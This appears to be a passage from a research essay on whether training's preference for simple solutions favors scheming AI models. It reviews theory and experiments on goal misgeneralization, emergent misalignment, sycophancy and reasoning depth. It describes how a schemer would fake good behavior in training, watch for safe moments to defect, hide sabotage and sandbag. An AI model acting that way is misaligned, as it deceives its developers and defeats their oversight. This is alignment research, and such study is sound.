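Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training responds to simplicity. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but under Solomonoff's weighting it would favor the simpler goal by about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith's conclusion fits a training process that favors simpler goals because they leave more parameters for other uses. Hubinger's fits a process that samples a solution of k bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. To choose between them, we would need to know how quickly probability falls with complexity in real training. Mingard and colleagues measured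 this for random networks, but only for functions with seven-bit inputs.

A very strong preference for simplicity would also imply that, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training would produce models with that goal even if hydrogen never came up. Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction. One could reply that concepts that were important in training are easier to turn into goals. But the developers' intended goal and reward itself were also important in training, so they would get the same advantage.

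Strong selection for simplicity could also remove a schemer's reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well to protect its goal from further training. If training would keep replacing that goal with simpler ones however the model behaved, good behavior wouldn't protect the goal. Hubinger suggested that a model might still behave well on the chance that its goal was the one training favors. Carlsmith replied that this reasoning wouldn't work for a model that could tell its goal wasn't the simplest.

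The usual explanation for why a simplicity prior works doesn't extend to goals. Preferring simple patterns helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple, but there is no true goal for a network to discover in the same way. Training might still favor simple goals as a side effect, but the prior's success in prediction isn't direct evidence of that.

### Simplicity against speed

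A preference for fast computation would favor aligned models over schemers. A schemer whose goal is to get gold coins has to work out that doing what its developers want now will get it more coins later, while an aligned model can start on the task at once.

Hubinger agrees but doubts that this will help much, because developers who strongly favored speed would get worse models. The evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data and larger ones did better. Hubinger concludes that models generalize well only if training favors simple algorithms over fast ones.

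The experiment can't easily separate simplicity from speed, though. A smaller network does less computation, but it also has fewer parameters, which makes its solution simpler by Carlsmith's measure. The result is therefore as much evidence against choosing the solution with the fewest parameters as against choosing the fastest one. Hubinger's interpretation holds only if simplicity is measured another way, such as by the length of a program that could run for longer on a larger network.

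Carlsmith tries to compare the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters that a simpler goal saves. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence, and a schemer needs at least ten of them to decide to behave well. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal saves about 0.0001% of the parameters, by the more generous of the estimates above. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving in parameters.

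Other parts of scheming could require more reasoning. A schemer has to keep checking whether it can safely act on its real goal, while its developers may be setting traps. Carlsmith compares this to living under intense surveillance by police who keep offering fake opportunities to commit crimes. A schemer that also sabotages its work has to hide the sabotage.

The comparison is very rough, as Carlsmith acknowledges. A percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters are different units, and nobody has established how to convert one to the other in training. The schemer might do its extra reasoning in parallel with the task, or store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out again. An ordinary transformer also runs all its layers on every token, so ten extra steps carry no penalty unless the task needs those layers. Both effects could be smaller than those of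 ordinary choices, such as when to stop training.

The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also concluded that a preference for both speed and simplicity would probably work against schemers. That conclusion has the same problem, since it depends on how much weight each property gets and on the language used to measure simplicity.

### When the order of learning matters

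The arguments so far are based on comparing finished models and leave out how training reaches them. David Wheaton argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default, largely because of the order in which models learn. A language model learns a great deal about human concepts before developers train it to pursue goals, so it would probably understand the intended goal before it had long-term goals of its own. Training could then direct it toward the intended goal before it had any reason to scheme.

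Hubinger gives a counterargument in his account of path-dependent training. A model can understand a goal without having it, and a pointer to the right concept is hard to get exactly right. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but could be a human. A model might similarly learn to obey whoever sits in a certain chair. Each such mistake lowers its reward, and training needs many small corrections to fix them all.

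Hubinger thinks that extending a proxy goal into the distant future is a much shorter change. Once the model cares about gold coins forever, it has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want, so its performance improves immediately. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change further.

Kirk doubted that this change is so easy. A model has to be able to plan over long periods before it can have a long-term goal, and some proxy goals, such as finishing a task on time, have no obvious long-term version. Hubinger's argument also assumes that training detects each small error in the pointer. If it doesn't, the model could keep a slightly wrong goal without becoming a schemer.

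The relevant measure here is how much the existing network has to change, not the length of the finished program. Hubinger calls the change to a long-term goal "really short and simple", and Wheaton's argument requires the change to the intended goal to be even easier. Both claims are about distances in a pretrained network's weights, and neither follows from the length of the sentences people use to describe the goals.

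### What each side would have to show

To show that simplicity favors schemers, Hubinger would need evidence that a real network that already represents both the intended goal and some long-term goal can adopt the long-term one with less added complexity. That complexity would have to include any extra machinery for long-term planning and deception. Hubinger would also need to show that training favors simplicity strongly enough for a difference of that size to outweigh the schemer's extra computation.

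Belrose and Pope would have to show not only that networks generalize well, but that the bias responsible for this also favors the intended goal over others that lead to the same behavior in training. Their claim that networks have no separate goals would also need evidence from models trained to plan over long periods, because the worry about schemers is most serious for those models.

Researchers could test part of this by training copies of one pretrained network to pursue different goals that the network already represents. They could compare how much data each goal requires, how far the weights move, and how much random change to the weights it takes to disrupt each goal. If intended goals consistently required larger and more fragile changes than arbitrary long-term ones, Hubinger's fourth premise would have direct support. If both kinds of goal gave similar results, simplicity would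 give little reason to expect one over the other.

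## Experiments on which goals training selects

Researchers can test which goal training selects by training an agent on data that fit two goals, then putting it in situations where the goals call for different behavior. Early experiments used small game-playing agents, and later ones used language models. Only some of them measured the simplicity of the goals independently of which goal training selected. Without such a measure, the claim that training selected the simpler goal can be circular, because the main evidence that the goal was simple is that training selected it.

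### Goal misgeneralization in games

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

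*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more of these experiments. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the upper-right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, keys opened chests, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected every key, although only half were useful.

In CoinRun, no training level distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games for a simulated mouse and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

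| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed for the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The last column is for ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. With fewer distinguishing levels, the agents did well on typical levels and pursued the proxy on the others.

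A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose each level offers a reward of at most 1, and one level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per level on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that a misgeneralizing agent can be nearly optimal. Their proof doesn't model inductive bias, so we can't use it to predict whether training will produce such an agent.

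They also tested a remedy in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of this method worked when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. In the most advanced version, the adversary could edit levels and was given the maximum reward for each. This version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried. But when the same adversary had to estimate the maximum reward, training with it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

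These agents were convolutional networks, a design commonly used for images, rather than transformers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure how simple the goals were. In the two cheese games, ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels to overcome the corner proxy as to overcome the dish proxy. Going to a fixed corner is probably simpler than finding cheese, while finding a dish probably isn't, so the result is weak evidence that training favors simpler goals. It is weak because the games also differ in other ways.

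Agents can also have strong preferences between goals that are equally short in English. An agent trained to reach a red cross could learn to seek red things or to seek crosses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional agents on one such goal or two in sequence, and tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color, and the agents preferred crosses more strongly than any other feature.

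The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences significantly. This is direct evidence of path dependence, which arguments about schemers often leave out. The effect was modest overall, since a model without the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it. Brown and Young used the agents' choices to infer which features were easier to learn, so their results can't independently confirm that training prefers simpler goals.

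### From a simple goal to a complex one

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note that Langosco and colleagues had suggested a bias toward simplicity as the main explanation for goal misgeneralization. They tested this kind of explanation in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. They measured complexity with the learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory, which is lower when more changes to the weights leave performance almost unaffected.

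They trained convolutional networks with the cheese in the corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Training typically went through three stages:

1. The agent moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. The average estimate of λ was 28.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. The estimate was 126.
3. It went straight to the cheese. The estimate was 329.

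These averages come from 25 networks. Each change of stage brought a rapid fall in regret and a rapid rise in λ, as the researchers had predicted from a theory of idealized Bayesian learning. According to the theory, after n episodes the learner still prefers the simpler behavior if

λ(complex) − λ(simple) > (n / ln n) × (regret of simple − regret of complex)

The left side is 203 with the estimates for the second and third stages. If going to the corner reduced reward by 0.1 per episode (an invented figure), the learner would switch to seeking the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If the cheese were always in the corner, the two behaviors would have equal regret and the learner would never switch. Networks do learn to seek the corner when the cheese is there in all their training levels.

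The estimates of λ measure how regret responds to small changes in the weights, which is separate from the order in which the behaviors appeared. But the researchers could only measure behaviors that training had already produced, and nobody has worked out exactly how gradient descent relates to the idealized learner. The simple behavior also has to earn some reward. Networks don't go through a corner-seeking stage when the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere.

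### Weighing a rule's length against its errors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a similar account based on minimum description length, in which the learner minimizes a total cost:

total cost = length of the rule + N × average cost of its errors

Here N is the number of training examples, and length and errors are both measured in bits. Suppose the intended rule is 20 bits longer than a proxy but reduces errors by 0.01 bits per example. After 1,000 examples it has saved 10 bits, which doesn't make up for its extra length. The two rules' totals are equal at 2,000 examples. Beyond that the intended rule has the lower total, by 30 bits at 5,000 examples.

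The saving depends on how often the rules disagree. If they disagreed a tenth as often, the saving would fall to about 0.001 bits and the switch would happen at about 20,000 examples. If the rules never disagreed in training, as in the arguments about schemers, the switch would never happen.

To test the account, Marty and colleagues had to measure the length of a rule inside a network. They used prequential coding, in which a network learns from more and more data and the researchers add up how much worse it predicts each new example than it will at the end of training:

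length ≈ Σᵢ (error after i examples − final error)

A rule that the network learns quickly therefore has a short length. To measure one rule at a time, the researchers shuffled all the features but one, so that only that feature could predict the answer.

The networks' task was to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its color, red or green, matched it 75% of the time. Networks relied on color when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

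In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the intended rule, which used shape, was right only 85% of the time. Color and a pattern along the edge of the image together determined the label exactly, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to color and the patterns, which would no longer help if the patterns changed. More data can therefore make a network worse at the intended task if the labels contain errors that a more complicated rule can predict.

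The account predicted well when these switches would happen. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 when the researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. However, the networks changed rules gradually, while the account predicts that they switch all at once.

This is the most direct test of whether a separately measured simplicity predicts what training selects. It also avoids choosing a programming language, because it measures each rule's length by how fast the network learns it. But for the same reason, we can't tell from the result why one rule is simpler than another, or whether the simpler rule has a shorter RASP program. The networks were small feed-forward networks without attention, and they learned to classify pictures rather than to pursue goals. Researchers could apply the same method to transformers.

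### Broad and narrow misalignment in language models

Experiments on language models are closer to the concerns about AI risk. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

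The training data fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave badly in general. Later work found the broad lesson in many settings. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with reinforcement learning as well as with training on examples. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it occurred in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Even the smallest kind of adapter could cause it. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged.)

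Soligo and Turner then investigated why training produces broad misalignment rather than narrow misalignment, in a 2025 research update, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. They fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to stop this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

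Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine finally produced a narrow version. It gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the network can represent the narrow solution, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

Soligo and Turner compared the two solutions in three ways, using a single added vector and two sizes of adapter:

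- They scaled the fine-tuned weights up and down and recorded the error on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower error, typically with a smaller parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the weights.
- They mixed noise into the weights, replacing x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is a random direction at right angles to x. The narrow solution's error rose faster at every noise level.
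- They removed the penalty from the narrow version and continued training. It became broadly misaligned.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that Soligo and colleagues (2026), using measures of efficiency and stability, also found the general solution much easier to reach.

These measures don't depend on which solution ordinary training selects, because Soligo and Turner forced the model to learn the other solution and then examined both. They also resemble the measurements that could help settle the dispute about schemers. But the broad solution had lower error on the training data, which could explain why training selected it, regardless of simplicity.

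A reader of the update found the lower error surprising, since both versions had learned to give bad medical advice. The reply was that the narrow version needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and training penalizes it heavily whenever it mistakes a medical question for a non-medical one. The reader doubted this, because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. Another possibility is that the penalty for changing other answers also made the medical data harder to fit.

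A different reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after being told to be subtly misaligned. Learning to follow that short instruction everywhere might be easier than learning to follow it only in medicine. Zhang and colleagues have evidence that this can't be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online, the lowest-rated answers produced broad misalignment. But the highest-rated ones produced some too, so part of the effect may come from models losing their earlier safety training.

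Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by trying different learning rate schedules when fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fit the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other questions. They didn't measure simplicity, and the failure of several schedules doesn't rule out a narrower solution.

### How general is the broad solution?

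Two 2026 papers disagree about whether the broad lesson is a single concept of bad behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never received the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. On this account, the broad lesson is easy to learn because the network already contains most of it, so fine-tuning may only have to make a small change that activates it.

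Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that emergent misalignment is a general switch to an evil persona. They fine-tuned models on harmful data and tested them with 822 prompts. Answers tended to be worse when the prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness. When they rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

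The internal directions also depended on the format. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. Both papers could be right if models share a concept of bad behavior across kinds of advice but not across very different formats. If so, whether the broad solution is simpler depends on how the training examples are written.

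Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers about how easily behavior changes back. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated training on bad and good financial advice and at first found that 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the quick recovery largely disappeared once the lengths matched. The comparison of narrow and broad solutions didn't rely on such recoveries, so this result doesn't overturn it, but it is a reason to repeat that comparison with more varied data.

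Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the best evidence on whether any of this is specific to transformers. They trained five models on unsafe advice in one field and measured unsafe advice in others. After they transformed the rates to spread out values near 0% and 100%, the results for each pair of fields fell close to a straight line. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variation. One model was Falcon Mamba, a state space model, so this kind of broad generalization doesn't seem to require a transformer. The fit was looser when they used four models to predict the fifth, explaining a median of 67% of the variation.

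The slope of the line measures how readily unsafe behavior spreads from the training field to the other one. In one of the models, changing the adapter size or the strength of weight decay, which penalizes large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. This is some evidence against the idea that training preferred the broad solution mainly because of its smaller parameter norm, since a stronger penalty on large weights should then have made the behavior spread more. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect, reducing the slope by a median of 0.28 in the same model. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the choice of layers made little difference. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how simple either behavior was.

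All these experiments measured answers to questions. A model that gives malicious advice in many fields has learned a broad pattern of behavior, but it need not have a long-term goal or a plan to deceive its developers.

### Can simplicity correct flawed feedback?

A preference for simple solutions could also help developers. If human raters make scattered mistakes, a model that learned what the raters intended might be simpler than one that reproduced every mistake. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture that this is true of pretrained language models, which already have concepts related to human values. In support, they cite experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of its errors.

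Harris and colleagues expect this to fail when the errors are systematic. If raters consistently reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that explains much of the feedback. In Marty and colleagues' second experiment, networks similarly learned a rule that could predict the mistakes in the labels. As a remedy, Harris and colleagues propose describing the evaluator in each training prompt, then describing an ideal evaluator when the model is in use.

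They tested this in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. Each training prompt included a label naming the slant. At test time the label was "UNBIASED", which the model had not seen in training. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which was 0% at test time.

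| Measure | Before fine-tuning | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrongly agreed with the user | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on addition problems | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the improvement came from the labels' content rather than from the extra text. The method recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. A model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles graded the political answers, which could have biased the grades toward some styles of writing. On addition problems, the results varied widely between runs. With correct labels, the model learned to follow the labels in six of nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

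Neither experiment measured simplicity, which served only as motivation. The addition task still comes close to testing the conjecture because of how Harris and colleagues set the rewards. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing. If those values were evenly spread, a model without labels would receive the same average reward either way, leaving aside a bonus for varied output. When the user was right, agreeing was also the correct response. Always agreeing and always telling the truth would therefore have received equal reward on average.

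The models without labels kept agreeing almost every time. A preference for simplicity could explain this, since agreeing takes no arithmetic. But the model also agreed almost every time before fine-tuning, and training may have left that behavior in place because the rewards didn't favor changing it. Repeating the experiment with a model that starts out truthful would help separate the two explanations.

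## Which goals a transformer-specific prior would favor

No published study appears to have measured the length of a goal in RASP. Hebbar planned something similar, but *Transformer inductive biases and RASP* contains only the plan. The nearest work is *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025), which presents a program in a true-or-false version of RASP for a transformer that models a planning problem. STRIPS is a formal language that describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The program describes how a world works but doesn't specify which outcome to aim for. Weiss and colleagues restricted RASP to tasks for which a person can write out a solution, and nobody can write one out for "help the user".

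We can therefore work out what would follow if training favored goals that are simple by some measure, but not whether it does.

The choice of programming language clearly matters for rules that resemble very small goals. "Follow the more frequent instruction" and "follow the latest instruction" are both one line in Python, but the first has a short C-RASP program and the second, which is the flip-flop problem, has none. Such rules are still very different from a goal like "help the user".

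### Building a goal from existing concepts

Hebbar's 2022 analysis of imitators instead measured an algorithm's length by the concepts it refers to. It assumed that pretraining gives a network reusable concepts and functions, that further training adds a short algorithm that refers to them by name, and that an interpreter inside the network runs this algorithm. Candidate algorithms share everything learned in pretraining, so they differ only in the added part. If a candidate gets some training examples wrong, its length also includes a list of corrections.

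An efficient code gives common items short names, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. Hebbar therefore estimated the length of a reference to a concept x as

length of reference ≈ −log₂(uses of x / uses of all concepts)

"Uses" here means uses of a concept in the network's own program, not mentions of it in the training text. Hebbar suggested that training examples that require a concept might make the program use it more often and so shorten its name.

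Suppose, using invented frequencies, that one reference in a thousand is to approval and one in a billion is to paperclips. Referring to approval then takes about 10 bits, and referring to paperclips takes about 30. With Hebbar's weighting of 2⁻ᵏ for k bits, the 20-bit difference favors approval by about a million to one. Hubinger used paperclips as the example of a very short goal in the argument for schemers, but by this measure the goal is long because the network rarely uses the concept.

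The weighting also cancels the logarithm, so a single-concept goal gets a prior weight equal to that concept's share of all references, and "simple" then means little more than "often used".

A goal that combines concepts is longer, unless the combination has its own name. In Hebbar's example, an algorithm made of four 15-bit references takes 60 bits. If the algorithm becomes well known under a single name, a network can refer to it by that name, which takes only about 40 bits even if it is one of a trillion notable things. Publishing a description of an algorithm could therefore make future networks more likely to adopt it, so Hebbar put the detailed comparison of candidates in a separate document and disguised the link to keep web crawlers away.

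The analysis usually favored "myopic" imitators, which copy a person's responses without aiming for any later outcome. One of the two leading candidates just calls the network's existing model of how people respond, which takes few extra bits because a network that predicts human text needs such a model anyway. This imitator sometimes lost to algorithms that could exploit flaws in the training signal. The other leading candidate predicts what the training set would contain. Hebbar warned that it generalizes terribly in some cases, so a model without long-term aims won't necessarily behave well.

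The result rests on assumptions that Hebbar thought false of real systems, and it also depends on the task. A model of people is most of the solution when the task is to imitate them, but other candidates become competitive when training rewards results.

### Four candidates

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates its answers. At least four kinds of motivation could earn high reward:

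- Learned heuristics: separate rules for separate situations, such as making tests pass or sounding confident.
- The intended goal: writing code that does what the user wants.
- Reward or good evaluations: doing whatever will score well.
- A long-term goal: scoring well now to gain influence that will serve the goal later.

If some of the tests are wrong, a model with the intended goal gets less reward than models with the other goals, because it won't break correct code to pass a faulty test.

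Forecasters disagree about these candidates. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, April 2025) reports three people's estimates of which goals would feature prominently in an imagined future system. Their probabilities for pursuit of reinforcement were 50%, 5% and 20%. They agreed more about mixtures, with all three giving a probability of 80% or 90% to a system that pursues one goal in some contexts and another elsewhere. The agent that learned to find cheese in a maze is a small example, since on Kokotajlo's reading it learned to go to the top-right region and look for the cheese only once there.

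### Program length and pretrained concepts

A bundle of heuristics gets longer with each new kind of situation if its rules have to be written out from scratch. A thousand rules of 30 bits each take 30,000 bits, while a single general goal might take 60. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that pursuit of reward and scheming may need fewer parameters because one motivation can produce good behavior in every situation. But if developers use only five kinds of reward, five rules may be enough, which would take 150 bits.

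These figures leave out the machinery that turns a goal into behavior. A program with the goal "get high reward" can't write code unless it also contains a planner and knowledge of programming. A network with a general goal probably needs many of the same coding heuristics as one without. A simplicity prior depends on the total length of each system, and those totals could differ much less than the lengths of the goals alone.

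A program that defines the intended goal without referring to people probably has to be long. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* describes the idea that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, so an AI that had to be finished without further study of humans would need a lot of data to specify them. A comment on *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* points out that the complexity is much lower given a snapshot of the internet. This lower complexity is more relevant to a language model, which has learned from such text.

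Pretraining may even supply something close to the whole intended goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, "act like a helpful assistant" could be a short reference to an existing character. But pretraining text also describes deceptive machines and characters obsessed with scores, so references to them could be short too. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, doubts that references to different concepts differ much in length.

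Under Hebbar's formula, the argument that schemers are likely because so many goals could motivate scheming depends on how often those goals are referenced, as well as how many there are. Suppose a million concepts could each serve as a long-term goal, and each accounts for one reference in a billion. Their combined weight is one in a thousand, the same as approval alone in the earlier example. If specifying "over the long term" takes another 10 bits, the combined weight falls to about one in a million. Different frequencies would give different totals.

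Mistakes in the reward could matter more than any of these differences. Suppose the reward marks the intended goal's answer wrong on 100 faulty tests, and each correction takes 10 bits. The corrections add 1,000 bits, far more than the 20 or 50 bits that might separate two references. A model that pursues reward needs no such corrections if it can predict the faults. The same tradeoff between a rule's length and its errors determines when a network switches rules.

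### Serial steps per token

A goal can be short to state but take many steps to act on. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a chain of computation a model can carry out between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. It breaks the network down into operations on at most two numbers and counts the steps in the longest chain where each operation depends on the one before. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because the network can add pairs in parallel, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For the Gemma 3 models, the upper limits ranged from 4,490 steps for the smallest model analyzed to 11,662 for the largest.

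Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, S is the input length, and the logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, 8,192 values per token and an input of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Making the input a thousand times longer would add only about 1,000 steps, but doubling the number of layers would double the total.

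Most of these steps are rounds of addition inside a layer, so 8,600 of them amount to fewer than 8,600 steps of reasoning. The limit still matters for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard class of planning problems. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

This measure favors heuristics, since the network only has to recognize a situation and apply a rule. The intended goal requires working out what the user wants, and pursuing reward requires predicting how the evaluator will respond. A model with a long-term goal also has to infer that scoring well now will help later, unless it has stored that conclusion.

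Current models seem able to make this extra inference. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that require chaining facts together, without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further advance. To answer one question, a model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. The author estimates that Astra can manage roughly four to five steps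 and Sol two to three, and guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) takes at most three. The test had only 24 prompts, but it suggests that limited depth is a weak reason to expect that models won't infer that good behavior serves a later goal, though planning an escape in a single pass would presumably take many more steps.

Changes in design could weaken the limit further. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the depth of a looped transformer by multiplying the depth of one loop by the number of loops. For a model that passes unreadable internal states forward instead of words, they multiply the depth of one pass by the number of such steps. They cite reports that Astra may be looped, although OpenAI's chief scientist says its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

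Written reasoning removes most of the restriction. Sheffield and colleagues count only the computation between written tokens, so by their measure a model that reasons in words has the depth of a single pass, however much it writes. The limit applies to planning that the model doesn't write down, whether the plan serves the user or a hidden goal.

### Sensitivity to small changes

A schemer has to distinguish training from a real opportunity to act on its goal. How sensitive this makes its behavior to small changes in the input depends on how cautious it is. Suppose a situation has 20 yes-or-no cues. If the schemer misbehaves whenever one particular cue is present, flipping that cue always changes its decision, so its average sensitivity is 1. If it misbehaves only when all 20 cues are present, it computes the AND of 20 bits, and its average sensitivity is almost as low as that of a model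 that never misbehaves. A preference for low sensitivity therefore works strongly against a careless schemer but hardly at all against a cautious one.

A model that pursues reward may switch more often. *The behavioral selection model* describes tests in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would accept, while a model that wants to remain in use might refuse to hide its motives. The reward-seeker's behavior depends on cues about what earns reward, while the other model's depends on whether its developers are likely to find out.

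The intended goal can also require high sensitivity, because adding "not" to a request should often reverse the response. All four candidates share this sensitivity on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't help rank them. Averaging sensitivity over training inputs could give a different ranking from averaging it over all possible inputs, as it did for the two versions of AND.

### Where the measures disagree

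The table gives the ranking that each measure suggests if the four candidates earn equal reward. The entries are inferences, not measurements.

| Candidate | Program length from scratch | Reference to pretrained concepts | Serial steps per token | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned heuristics | Long if training is varied | Short for each rule, but many rules | Fewest | Depends on how often the rules switch |
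| Intended goal | Probably long | Short if a matching concept exists | Depends on the task | No extra switching |
| Reward or good evaluations | Shorter, but requires a model of the evaluator | Probably short | Must predict the evaluator | Extra switching when incentives change |
| Long-term goal | The goal can be very short | Short only for frequently used concepts | Usually the most | Very low if cautious, high if careless |

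The measures of simplicity disagree most about long-term goals. These goals look simple when we measure the goal alone, from scratch. They lose much of that advantage when frequently used concepts are easier to refer to, and they do worst when we count serial steps.

Heuristics have the opposite pattern, with few steps but a long description. The variety of training may matter more for them than the exact description language. *The behavioral selection model* argues that whenever a model faces a new situation where it has no suitable rule but knows what would earn reward, training will strengthen more general motivations. If there are few such situations, a bundle of rules could last through training.

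We can't yet combine the columns because no study has established how much one extra serial step counts relative to one extra bit.

### Starting from a pretrained model

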